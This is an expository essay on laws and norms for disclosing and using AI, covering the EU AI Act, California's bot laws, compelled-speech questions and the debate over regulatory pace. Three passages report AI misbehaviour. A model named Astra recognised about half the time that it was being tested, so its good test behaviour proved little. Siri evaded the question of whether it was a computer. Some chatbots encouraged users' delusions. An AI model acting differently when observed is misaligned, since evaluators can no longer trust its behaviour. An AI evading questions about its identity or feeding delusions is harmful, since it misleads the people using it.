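# Social norms and laws on disclosing and using AI as its capabilities grow

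## What disclosure rules and use rules are, and why the pace of AI matters

Disclosure rules determine when someone must reveal that artificial intelligence (AI) is being used. Use rules determine what people may do with AI and which decisions a human must make or be able to reverse. Some of these rules are laws, enforced by regulators and penalties. Many more are expectations that colleagues, teachers and customers have of one another, and many of these are still unsettled. Both kinds apply even to small matters, such as a complaint about a bill.

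Suppose a customer writes to her broadband company about being charged twice, and a chatbot answers. A notice in the chat window that she is dealing with an AI system is an *interaction disclosure*. The European Union requires one under Article 50 of its AI Act, the transparency article that has largely applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the duty does not cover simple rules-based auto-replies, which do not count as AI, or a human agent who runs a draft through an AI tool before sending it, because the customer is then dealing with a person. The customer could therefore read the same sentences from the same model with a notice if a chatbot sends them and without one if a human agent does.

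If the company then sends her a video in which a computer-generated presenter explains the bill, a caption saying so is a *content label*, a notice that people can see or hear. The file may also carry a *machine-readable mark*, such as a watermark or signed metadata, that software can detect but she won't notice. The mark is for people who check the video later, perhaps after someone has cropped out the caption. In EU law these duties fall on different parties. The provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, must build in the chatbot's notice and the mark. The deployer, which uses the system in its professional activity, must label deep fakes and some published texts. One company can be both, such as a firm that makes deep fakes with a generator it built itself, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency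 obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

The human agent who polished her apology with AI could tell the customer so. That would be an *authorship disclosure*, a person's statement that she used AI to produce her work. Article 50 does not require it of her, so it depends on her employer's policy and her own sense of decency. A *notice of an AI-assisted decision* is different. If a model scored the customer's claim and recommended refusing the refund, the notice would tell the customer that AI helped make the decision. It could come in a letter signed by a person, from a company that has no chatbot.

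None of these notices stops the company from doing anything. Article 50 requires transparency about AI but does not restrict it, as the law firm Paul, Weiss put it in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. Restrictions come from *limits on use*. For example, call centres can use software that infers anger from a voice. The AI Act forbids employers, with narrow exceptions, to use such software on their staff, and Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) includes tracking call-centre workers' anger among the Commission's examples of what the ban covers. The ban does not extend to the customer on the same call, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The company must instead notify the customer, since Article 50 obliges deployers to inform people whom they expose to emotion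 recognition.

The remaining kind of rule requires *human oversight*, meaning that a person can understand, check, override or stop an AI system. For the double charge, an employee would need the time to review a refused refund and the authority to grant it.

### Norms, laws and what lies between them

The agent who wonders whether to admit that AI polished her apology is looking for a *social norm*, a shared expectation about how people should behave that is maintained by approval and disapproval rather than by law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes norms from common habits. People brush their teeth in the morning whatever others do, but whether they follow shared rules of fairness depends on what they expect of one another. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a norm if they believe that others follow it and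 that others think they should too. Their private opinion of what is right may matter less than either belief.

People can therefore misjudge the norm around them. The encyclopedia gives the case of landlords who all said they would rent to an unmarried couple, yet guessed that only half of other landlords would. An office could be in the same position if everyone uses AI and is relaxed about it but nobody says so. For the same reason, a survey of what people think about AI use is not enough to show which norm governs it.

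People enforce norms themselves, without bringing a case. The encyclopedia article *Norms* notes that their sanctions can be material, like a bonus or a fine, or symbolic, like a word of disapproval. *Social Norms & Law* (O'Donnell, 2007) says they can be "swift and cutting". A customer who discovers that a machine wrote the apology she received can tell her friends the same evening. A law needs a legislature to write it and officials to apply it. For Article 50, those officials are mostly in national market surveillance authorities, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation of the text. Legal enforcement is slow, but it can compel a company that does not care what its customers think.

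*Soft law* lies between norms and law, and consists of guidelines, standards and codes that nobody has to obey, such as the Commission's guidelines on Article 50. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant defends it as the least bad option for AI but acknowledges its weaknesses. Companies follow guidelines when they have their own reasons to, such as making products that must work with other firms' products or improving their reputation. Getting them to follow guidelines that reduce their profit is harder, and his example is a guideline against manipulating people. Design also governs behaviour without a written rule. Lawrence Lessig argued in 1999 that the architecture of a technology works as regulation, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies this point to AI. For example, a designer who leaves out of a chat window any button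 for reaching a person has decided one question about human oversight before a regulator considers it.

A norm becomes a law when a legislature writes it down. Setman and Kelly (2020) give the example of which side of the road to drive on, an informal rule that is also part of formal law. A law can also produce a norm by changing what people expect. Once every chatbot has to disclose that it is a chatbot, customers may come to resent a human agent who hides that AI drafted her reply, even though no statute requires her to mention it. Smoking in public without asking has become unacceptable within living memory. Many governments banned indoor smoking over the same decades, and it is hard to say how far either change would have gone without the other.

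A parliament can amend a law on a chosen date, but the philosopher Ryan Muldoon has argued that there is no simple way to change a norm on purpose. Bad norms can also persist despite the harm they do. Corruption, for example, can continue even when it brings a society to the brink of collapse.

### Three levels of control

The declared aim of most of these rules is that people remain in control, which can mean quite different things.

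If the customer is told she is talking to an AI, she can decide how far to believe it and whether to ask for a person. Recital 132 of the AI Act similarly justifies interaction disclosure as a way to let people make informed decisions, avoid relying on AI too much and adjust their trust to what they are dealing with.

For the company, it means control over its decisions. Someone there can explain why the system refused the refund, reverse the refusal, and change the refund policy if the refusals turn out to be wrong. Human oversight mainly provides this kind of control, and a notice to the customer does not.

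For a society, it means control over direction, including the ability to change course. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, called this "social control of technology". In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling explain it as the opportunity for people and interests that are usually excluded to influence the direction of innovation.

Control over AI at one level does not guarantee control at another. Suppose every customer picks a company's chatbot because it answers at once. The company closes its telephone line, its competitors do the same, and the employees who knew how to resolve unusual complaints find other work. Customers who now want to talk to a person cannot, even though each of them chose the chatbot freely and with full notice, and nobody chose this result. Conversely, a parliament may firmly control the technology as a whole while an individual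 claimant faces a refusal that no official can explain.

### Why the pace matters

Rules about AI depend on assumptions about what AI does, and those assumptions go out of date. A chatbot that only gives opening hours needs at most a notice that it is AI. Once the same chatbot can grant or refuse a refund, that notice leaves out what the customer most needs to know, and oversight becomes the pressing issue. Later, the customer may send an AI agent, a system that takes actions to complete tasks in several steps, to argue on her behalf. DLA Piper notes that Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers agents intended to interact with the people who instruct them or with other people along the way. If the company's software and the customer's software settle the matter between themselves, there may be no person in the exchange to inform.

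Some AI governance schemes decide which developers must manage risks based on how much computing power was used to train a model. Developers can now also improve a model by using more computing power when it runs, which may undermine those thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also notes that AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

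Collingridge had described a version of this difficulty, the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is young, a society could steer it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Control becomes harder because businesses, workers and users arrange themselves around the technology and acquire an interest in keeping it. The broadband company could reopen its telephone line, but it would have to hire and train the staff again, and its cheaper competitors would have no reason to wait.

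Collingridge's remedies, as Genus and Stirling list them, include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and managing entrenchment so that people can still correct a decision. He did not conclude that society should forbid technologies whose effects it cannot foresee. Genus and Stirling complain that many writers cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument.

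Control of new technologies since 1980 has gone better than the starkest form of the dilemma would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Control succeeded where a new product caused harm in a familiar way, as when a novel car engine emits pollutants whose chemistry is already known. It also succeeded in nuclear power and civil aviation, where a fairly small number of competent organisations could build precaution into equipment and routine. Regulators often acted late and then caught up. In the article's words, "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first"; the cleanup came afterwards. The article counts this as success only if the damage in the meantime is not sudden or irreversible.

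The article compares cases and measures nothing about AI, but it reports that risk management has gone worse where the danger depends on how people and politics respond to an innovation, and where the new capability is diffuse and loosely defined. A general-purpose chatbot fits both descriptions, and there is no settled scientific framework for its effects on trust or on people's habits of judgment.

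The *pacing problem* is that law changes more slowly than technology, so old rules fit badly or no rule exists. Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". The name became common with Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's 2011 book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, which was subtitled *The Pacing Problem*. The sociologist William Ogburn had described a similar idea, *cultural lag*, in 1922, which Simply Psychology's *Cultural Lag in Sociology* explains as beliefs, norms and laws trailing behind tools. Ogburn grouped norms with laws, but new norms can form quickly, even among strangers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so manners around AI may well change before the law does. Marchant sees a problem with the scope of regulation as well as its speed.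 He told ASU News for *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that regulators traditionally look at safety and efficacy, while new technologies also raise questions of privacy and autonomy that fall outside that remit.

Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem are different obstacles to regulation. Even a parliament that could legislate overnight would face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know what to forbid. The pacing problem would remain if it did know but took four years to pass the bill. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, however, called the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem" with early control built in as the answer, in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018).

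People who accept that law lags behind technology disagree about how to respond. Some want to act early, before the technology takes root, and others want to legislate less. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a rule may rest on conditions that no longer hold when it takes effect, and that the urge to legislate is more often than not stronger than the case for it. To avoid the choice between acting early and legislating less, Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes passing laws now whose stricter parts take effect automatically as models grow more powerful. Thierer expects societies to adapt and "muddle through", as they have before. Most of the experts whom *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed on European AI policy expected AI development to outstrip governments' capacity to regulate it within a decade. One of them rejected the framing, arguing that regulation sets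 out the values to which new technologies must conform, "not the other way around". That objection has some force for disclosure, because a rule that people should know when they are dealing with a machine still applies when the machine improves, though the means of carrying it out might become outdated.

Four views of what to do have taken shape:

- Governments should require AI systems and AI-made content to declare themselves, so that people can judge for themselves how far to trust them.
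- Norms should settle through use, with law stepping in where particular harms appear, because nobody can yet say which practices people will come to accept.
- Some uses are wrong or dangerous even when everyone knows about them, and the law should forbid those outright.
- Gradual adaptation, however sensible each step looks, may not be enough to stop people from losing their hold on the outcome.

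The case for each comes first, and after it the evidence on the questions that divide them.

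## The case for requiring AI systems to identify themselves

*Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) proposes a law that would require designers to build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and would require every such system to identify itself at the start of any interaction. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, took the idea from an 1865 British law that required a person with a red flag to walk in front of any motor vehicle on the road. He named the proposal after Alan Turing, whose test a machine passes if people mistake it for a human. Systems would also have to identify themselves to other machines. Walsh wrote that a buyer who sends a bot to negotiate the price of a car wants the dealer's side to identify itself as a bot or a person.

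Walsh's reasons were mostly about mistakes. A machine could impersonate someone we trust and trick us into following its instructions. People also credit machines with qualities they lack, and students whom Walsh let play with a robot dog soon ascribed feelings to it. Walsh had himself mistaken a person for a machine at a self-service checkout, where he assumed an algorithm was recognising the fruit until a friend pointed out that a human operator was doing it by camera.

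Walsh also tried Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Asked whether it was a computer, Siri replied that it could neither confirm nor deny its "existential status". Asked whether it was human, it replied that it was an assistant and that nothing else mattered. Walsh granted that Siri fooled almost nobody, but the precedent of millions of phones pretending, however badly, to be human bothered him, because some people, such as small children and patients with dementia, could already be fooled by less.

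Walsh did not defend the original red flag law. It restricted cars more than safety required, the railways profited from it, and parliament withdrew it in 1896. He kept only the principle that the public deserves a warning until society has adjusted, and he thought society might one day repeal a Turing law too. The comparison is weak here, because people got used to cars that they could see and hear coming, while a chatbot becomes harder to recognise as it improves. Knowing that chatbots exist does not help a customer decide whether she is talking to one now.

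In a May 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared AI systems that pass for human with forged banknotes and called them "counterfeit people". Societies have long treated forgery as a very serious crime, and Dennett wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them on. He called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" in a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*.

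Dennett's argument concerns politics more than individual mistakes. In the passage quoted in *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (Wadler, 2023), he starts from the premise that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. Counterfeit people can distract and confuse citizens and exploit their fears, and they give the richest and most powerful companies and governments control over public attention. Citizens may then agree, step by step, to their own subjugation. The comparison with money suggests a further harm. Forged notes hurt even people who never receive one, because shopkeepers start to doubt every note. Similarly, a person who can't rule out that a stranger is a machine has less reason to trust any stranger.

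### Duplex and California's 2018 bot law

On 8 May 2018, at Google's annual developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of a system called Duplex making phone calls to book a haircut and to ask a restaurant about a table. The voice hesitated and said "mm-hmm", and the people who answered gave no sign of knowing that they were talking to software. The audience loved it, but critics, including the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, were appalled. Within days Google promised to build disclosure into the product, and in public trials that summer the calls opened with a statement that they were automated.

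People who use Siri know it is an AI, but the receptionist at the hair salon had not bought an AI system or agreed to talk to one. She answered the phone at work, and Google had decided whether she would learn that the caller was an AI. Most later disclosure rules protect people in her position as well as the system's own users.

California was already considering a bill that state senator Robert Hertzberg had introduced in February 2018, mainly with fake social-media accounts in mind. Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 28 September. Since July 2019 it has been unlawful in California to use a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law is narrow because a prosecutor must show that the operator meant to deceive, and because it covers only websites and apps, so a phone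 call like the one to the salon appears to fall outside it.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later analysed AB 410, a bill to simplify that law. The case for the bill was that chatbots were becoming harder to detect and that the requirement was modest, since it would not ban bots but only make them disclose what they are.

### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) requires no proof that anyone meant to deceive. Providers must build a notice into any system that interacts with people. A provider is anyone who puts such a system on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission counts a company as a provider if it builds a chatbot for its own website, or if it retrains another firm's system and releases it under its own brand. Developers who release their systems under open-source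 licences are not exempt.

The duty applies if a system meets four criteria:

- It is an AI system, which leaves out rules-based auto-replies.
- Its provider intends it to interact, so that information or actions pass in both directions. A spam filter does not do this, and neither does a camera that opens a door when it recognises a face.
- The interaction is direct, typically in real time or close to it, with no person in between.
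- The other party is a natural person. Calls between back-end systems whose results never reach anyone do not count, although Walsh would have included them.

A company cannot avoid the third criterion just because an employee could have stepped in. The employee must have reviewed the message and sent it as the customer's main contact. The Commission's examples of covered systems include voice assistants, social-media bots, coding agents and robotic pets. Researchers testing whether listeners can tell a machine's voice from a human one do not have to give the notice, which would ruin the experiment, but the exemption ends if they use the system for anything else.

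Providers may omit the notice when a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI system. The standard comes from the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. A provider must first identify who is likely to encounter the system, including unintended users, and then judge how much an average member of that audience would notice. The Commission wants the exception to apply only when there is almost no doubt. It would exempt a code-review chatbot that only professional developers can use, or a single-player game character that is plainly artificial to every player, but not helpdesk chatbots on online platforms, because customers may think a person is replying. Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird, writing for Conventus Law (2026) about the May draft of the guidelines, considers the exception largely unavailable to systems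 open to the general public.

The Commission's reasoning conflicts with Walsh's guess that the need for a warning would pass. Consumers who know about chatbots in general may still not recognise one in a given conversation, and human-like systems are harder to recognise. On this reading, the exception narrows as AI improves.

Undercover systems legally authorised to detect or investigate crime are also exempt, but a police chatbot that the public uses to report crimes is not.

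The notice must reach the person no later than the first interaction, and it must be clear, easy to tell apart from its surroundings, and accessible to people with disabilities. The provider may choose the method. A chatbot can open by stating that it is AI, and a phone system can say so aloud. Several common practices are not enough on their own, including a clause in the terms and conditions, a watermark that only software can read, the word "assistant", and the statement that "this system uses LLMs". One prominent notice is usually enough, and the Commission warns that too many teach people to ignore them. But it expects reminders where users are vulnerable or may grow attached, as with companion chatbots, and where they are more likely to be misled, as in financial advice or complaints handling. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks what they are talking to.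 Siri's replies to Walsh would have failed this requirement, and the word "assistant" would not have been enough.

Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* (2026) discusses the borderline case of a shop that calls its chatbot "Robot Buddy" and never mentions AI. The law firm thinks a name like that could often be enough disclosure, but doubts whether regulators and courts will agree.

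Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion risks up to €30 million. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. Some authorities are readier than others, and Gleiss Lutz reported after the August start date that Germany's implementing law was still going through parliament, though competitors and consumer groups there may be able to seek injunctions in the meantime.

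### Agents that act for someone else

The AI Act does not contain the word "agent". According to Belitz, the Commission considered adding agents through the digital omnibus, a law amending the Act, but decided against it. It covered them in the guidelines instead. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) settled the guidelines' text on 20 July 2026 but postponed formal adoption, and with it the date the guidelines start to apply, until translations were ready. Article 50 still took effect on 2 August.

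Under the guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The Commission reasons that people should be able to see where a message comes from, who delegated the authority and who answers for the consequences. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will meet once a customer deploys it. In that case, they must build the agent to disclose itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. Belitz said the draft extends disclosure from situations where contact is certain to those where it is plausible. He pointed out that the Commission made this change by interpretation, on a question the legislators had left open.

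A homeowner with a leaking roof asks an AI agent to get quotes from three roofers. The company that sells the agent is the provider, so the duty to disclose falls on it and not on her. The agent writes its own emails and reads the replies, so the interaction is two-way and direct. A roofer is a natural person even when he answers for a firm, and the Commission says expressly that such contacts count. It is also not obvious to him that software wrote a polite, well-spelt enquiry. The email therefore needs a line at the top such as "An AI agent is sending this message on behalf of Anna Keller". "Anna Keller's assistant" would not be enough, because that could describe a person.

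If the roofer writes back to ask whether he is dealing with a person, the agent has to disclose again. If he has his own agent to handle enquiries, the two systems could exchange messages that nobody reads, and those would not require a notice. But the homeowner's agent can't easily tell whether a person or an AI is behind an address, so its provider has to build in the notice anyway. The agent also has to make a disclosure to the homeowner at key steps, such as when it reports the quotes or asks her to authorise a booking, including when it has relied on another AI system's figures. If she reviews the draft and sends it herself, the duty no longer applies.

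The notice helps the roofer because preparing a quote can take him an evening, and an agent can ask thirty roofers as easily as three. If he knows that software sent the enquiry, he might ask for a phone call with the homeowner before he climbs a ladder. With the homeowner's name, he also knows whom to hold to the booking.

The requirement that an agent name its principal has a weaker legal basis than the rest. Article 50(1) obliges providers to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system, but it does not mention the principal. A provider whose agents admitted to being AI but kept their principals' names private could argue that it had complied, and the Court of Justice would have to decide. A dishonest agent can also name anyone as its principal unless there is some way to check, and the Commission suggests that agents could eventually prove who they are with credentials stored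 in the EU's digital identity wallets.

### California's AB 1609

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, eight years to the day after Brown signed the bot law. The enacted statute, reprinted in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California. These businesses may not represent a customer service chatbot as human. If a reasonable person is likely to be misled, they must also clearly disclose that the chatbot is not human. The disclosure must be in the medium of the conversation, so on a phone call it must be spoken.

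An EU provider must tell people they are dealing with an AI unless it can show that this is obvious, while a Californian business must do so only where people are likely to be misled, and a public prosecutor would have to prove that likelihood.

AB 1609 goes beyond Article 50(1) by requiring that customers be able to ask for a human agent during business hours, using an ordinary command or menu choice. The company must then make a good faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. Once connected, they should not wait more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. Walsh had ended his paper by imagining a phone line that warns callers about an AI bot and lets them press 1 for a real person.

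The first version of the bill was stricter. The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), the bill's author, announced that it would require a human to be available within five minutes, arguing that people who can't reach one may lose access to housing, health care or utilities. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the time limits too rigid. CalChamber (2026), leading a business coalition, objected that the bill covered free services and didn't make clear which Californians it protected. The legislature raised the limit to 15 minutes, added the appointment provision, limited the bill to paid services and based residence on the account address. It also provided that companies meet the good faith test if they use commercially reasonable practices designed to comply. The Assembly then approved the amended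 bill by 58 votes to 18.

The statute exempts hospitals' health care communications, consumer reporting agencies, lines reserved for other businesses, and telecoms and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's service rules. Penalties reach $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the statute does not define a violation. If every conversation counts separately, a thousand undisclosed chats could cost almost $10 million. Otherwise, the penalties are trivial for a company of this size. Customers can't sue under the statute directly, but the National Law Review notes that they may still try through California's general law against unlawful business practices.

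Utah and Maine have disclosure laws that don't require businesses to give people a way to reach a human. Maine's law applies when a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Utah's general rule for consumer transactions requires disclosure only if the customer clearly asks, so it helps people who already suspect they are talking to an AI.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that forbid it. The Supreme Court protected anonymous leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), decided while the bot bill was before the legislature, it found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring pregnancy clinics to post notices about state services. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed early drafts of the bot bill on similar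 grounds. People write bots to post poems, jokes and political protest. If platforms must act on reports of undisclosed bots, a person accused by an opponent of being a bot may have to reveal her identity to prove she is human. The legislature dropped the requirement for platforms to act on reports and limited the law to deception in sales and elections.

Supporters of disclosure have a good legal argument for requiring it in commercial settings. Since *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court has let states require advertisers to include plain facts that prevent deception, as long as the burden is not undue. *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) offers a closer parallel to AI disclosure. The Court struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their collections went to charity, but added that a state could make them disclose that they were professionals.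 A customer service chatbot that identifies itself as AI discloses the same sort of fact. Neither case involved a machine, so they don't settle the question for AI.

The objection is stronger against the EU's rule for agents, because naming the principal reveals who is behind the agent, while saying "I am an AI system" does not. A resident can put awkward questions to her local council in an anonymous letter. If she sends an agent instead, it is supposed to give her name, and neither of the two exceptions to Article 50(1) would help her. The Commission lists freedom of expression among the values that the transparency rules should preserve, but its guidance on agents makes no allowance for anonymity.

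### Whether the law against deception is enough

Consumer protection law barred companies from deceiving their customers before any of these laws existed. Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026) notes that it may already require disclosure where the use of a bot could mislead. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading actions and omissions, and the seller of a service that runs on AI, such as a companion app, may have to say so before the customer signs up. These duties apply even where the AI is obvious. One argument against a special rule for AI is that it duplicates the general one and will become outdated sooner.

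The general rule against deception is partly enough for a shop's chatbot. It offers less protection when nothing is for sale, or when the customer can't show that the disguise affected her purchase. For example, a false apology from a chatbot posing as an employee may never change what anyone buys. Courts also apply the general rule after the fact, while providers covered by Article 50(1) know before launch what they have to build.

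The roofer's case shows the larger gap. EU unfair-practices law protects consumers against traders. The roofer is the trader, and a consumer's software sends him the disguised message, so the law does not protect him. The salon receptionist who answered Duplex was in much the same position. As more people hand errands to AI agents, more of the people their software contacts will be at work and outside consumer law.

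Laws against deception are still needed when AI use is fully disclosed. Gleiss Lutz gives the example of an advertisement with an AI-generated celebrity testimonial and a correct AI label. Viewers may still believe that the celebrity endorses the product, and German courts could then treat the advertisement as unfair.

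## The case for letting norms settle through use

A disclosure law covers the encounters its drafters thought of. People who would rather let norms settle first doubt that anyone can predict those encounters well yet, and they think there is time to learn what they will be. The best-known argument that there is time appears in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote it with Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there.

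"AI as Normal Technology" describes AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades. It argues against the expectation that AI will become something like a separate, superintelligent species. It describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

### Four stages and what slows each one

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns methods into products. *Adoption* is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of its use, and for a disruptive technology it can require new kinds of organisation, new social norms and new laws. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, gives an example from law. The next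 version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool en masse is diffusion.

Invention can be quick, though Narayanan and Kapoor see limits on its speed, including the cost of computing power and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. Their conclusion does not depend on those limits, because they expect AI's benefits and harms to come mostly from its use.

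Innovation is slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but safety limited how fast each round could grow, and the process took more than two decades. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the condition.

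Adoption depends on habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A year later its share of working hours was 5.7%, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis research cited in The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026).

Diffusion is the slowest stage of technological change. Electric dynamos hardly affected productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines, given workers more autonomy, and changed their hiring and training.

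Changes in norms are part of AI's diffusion and one of the things that slow it. The broadband company can't sensibly let an AI system handle refunds until it has decided who answers for a wrong refusal and how a customer can challenge one. If most companies have to work this out before they can rely on AI, customers and employees will form a view of acceptable practice while AI is still spreading, and a legislature can later write what worked into law.

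### Later clarifications

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that powerful technologies usually have social effects nobody foresaw, correcting the many readers who had taken "normal" to mean predictable. The spread of AI companions and the delusions that some chatbots encouraged had surprised most observers, while the election manipulation by AI that many people had predicted had not materialised. This unpredictability is part of their case against fixing rules in advance. They want governments to invest in *resilience*, the capacity to absorb harm and correct course.

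They also insisted that the quality of a new model is not evidence for or against their view, because their timetable depends on what happens after a model exists. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but that includes transcribing dictated notes. The share who ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

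In another clarification, Narayanan and Kapoor say they were wrong to attribute the feeling that AI is moving unusually fast to bias, though they still expect habits and organisations to change slowly. Home internet access spread slowly because computers were expensive, so many people practised at work or at a friend's house before they bought one. Families worked out manners for the internet during those years. A new AI capability reaches everyone at once, and people have to decide whether to use it as soon as they hear of it, so those who take up a chatbot today have no similar period to work out manners for it.

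### Releasing systems in stages

AI developers have made a related argument about their own products. In February 2019 OpenAI released a small version of its language model GPT-2 and held back the full version until November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), the company argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI and put regulation in place. In this practice, which it calls *iterative deployment*, the company releases a system, watches how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one.

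Narayanan and Kapoor think society has time even if laboratories race ahead. Under iterative deployment, society has only as much time as the developer allows between releases. By 2026 some developers were saying this was too little. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", as quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the plan within hours, according to PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*. One software executive told PYMNTS that the laboratories had a financial reason to ease off, since most of their business customers don't use the newest models. If she is right, a pause at the frontier would do those customers little harm and give them time to catch up.

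OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model that was extremely good at hacking, shows how firm the stages are in practice. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, credits the company with pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, an expensive step that developers rarely take. But Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in the tests proved little. By her account, the testers told OpenAI that they could not establish whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. She adds that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A competitor can therefore shorten the time society gets to adjust.

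### Lines drawn too early

Lawmakers have to define the categories they regulate, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that these definitions may "prematurely freeze" products and business models. For example, a law may class insurance as a high-risk field, even though an insurer may use one AI system to decide claims and another only to turn scanned forms into text. Laws that separate fully automated decisions from all others create a similar problem. If a company found a good way to supervise a system without having a person approve each decision, the law would still burden it as heavily as a company that doesn't supervise its system at all.

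*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives two cases from the early internet. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and the executive later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The red flag law from which Walsh borrowed his idea is an older example of the same mistake.

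Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who expects societies to muddle through, goes further and argues for "permissionless innovation". *Radical Optionality*, a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, describes this as limiting government to enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself through voluntary standards. Narayanan and Kapoor do not go that far, and call the choice between regulation and diffusion "a false tradeoff". An American law of 2000, for example, made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rules for small drones led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. Both gave people a clear basis for using something new, so the objection to legislating early is an objection to badly drawn rules, and a legislature that waits can still write those.

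### Notices that people stop reading

Another objection applies even to disclosure mandates that cover the right cases. People may stop noticing disclosures that they see everywhere, as the European Commission itself warns in its guidelines on Article 50.

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) reports three experiments on cookie banners, using a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. Moving the banner to another part of the screen changed how many people interacted with it, and designs that nudged visitors towards a choice strongly affected what they chose. The design would have mattered less if people had been weighing what the notice said. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people save their cookie preferences in the browser, partly to reduce the number of banners they see.

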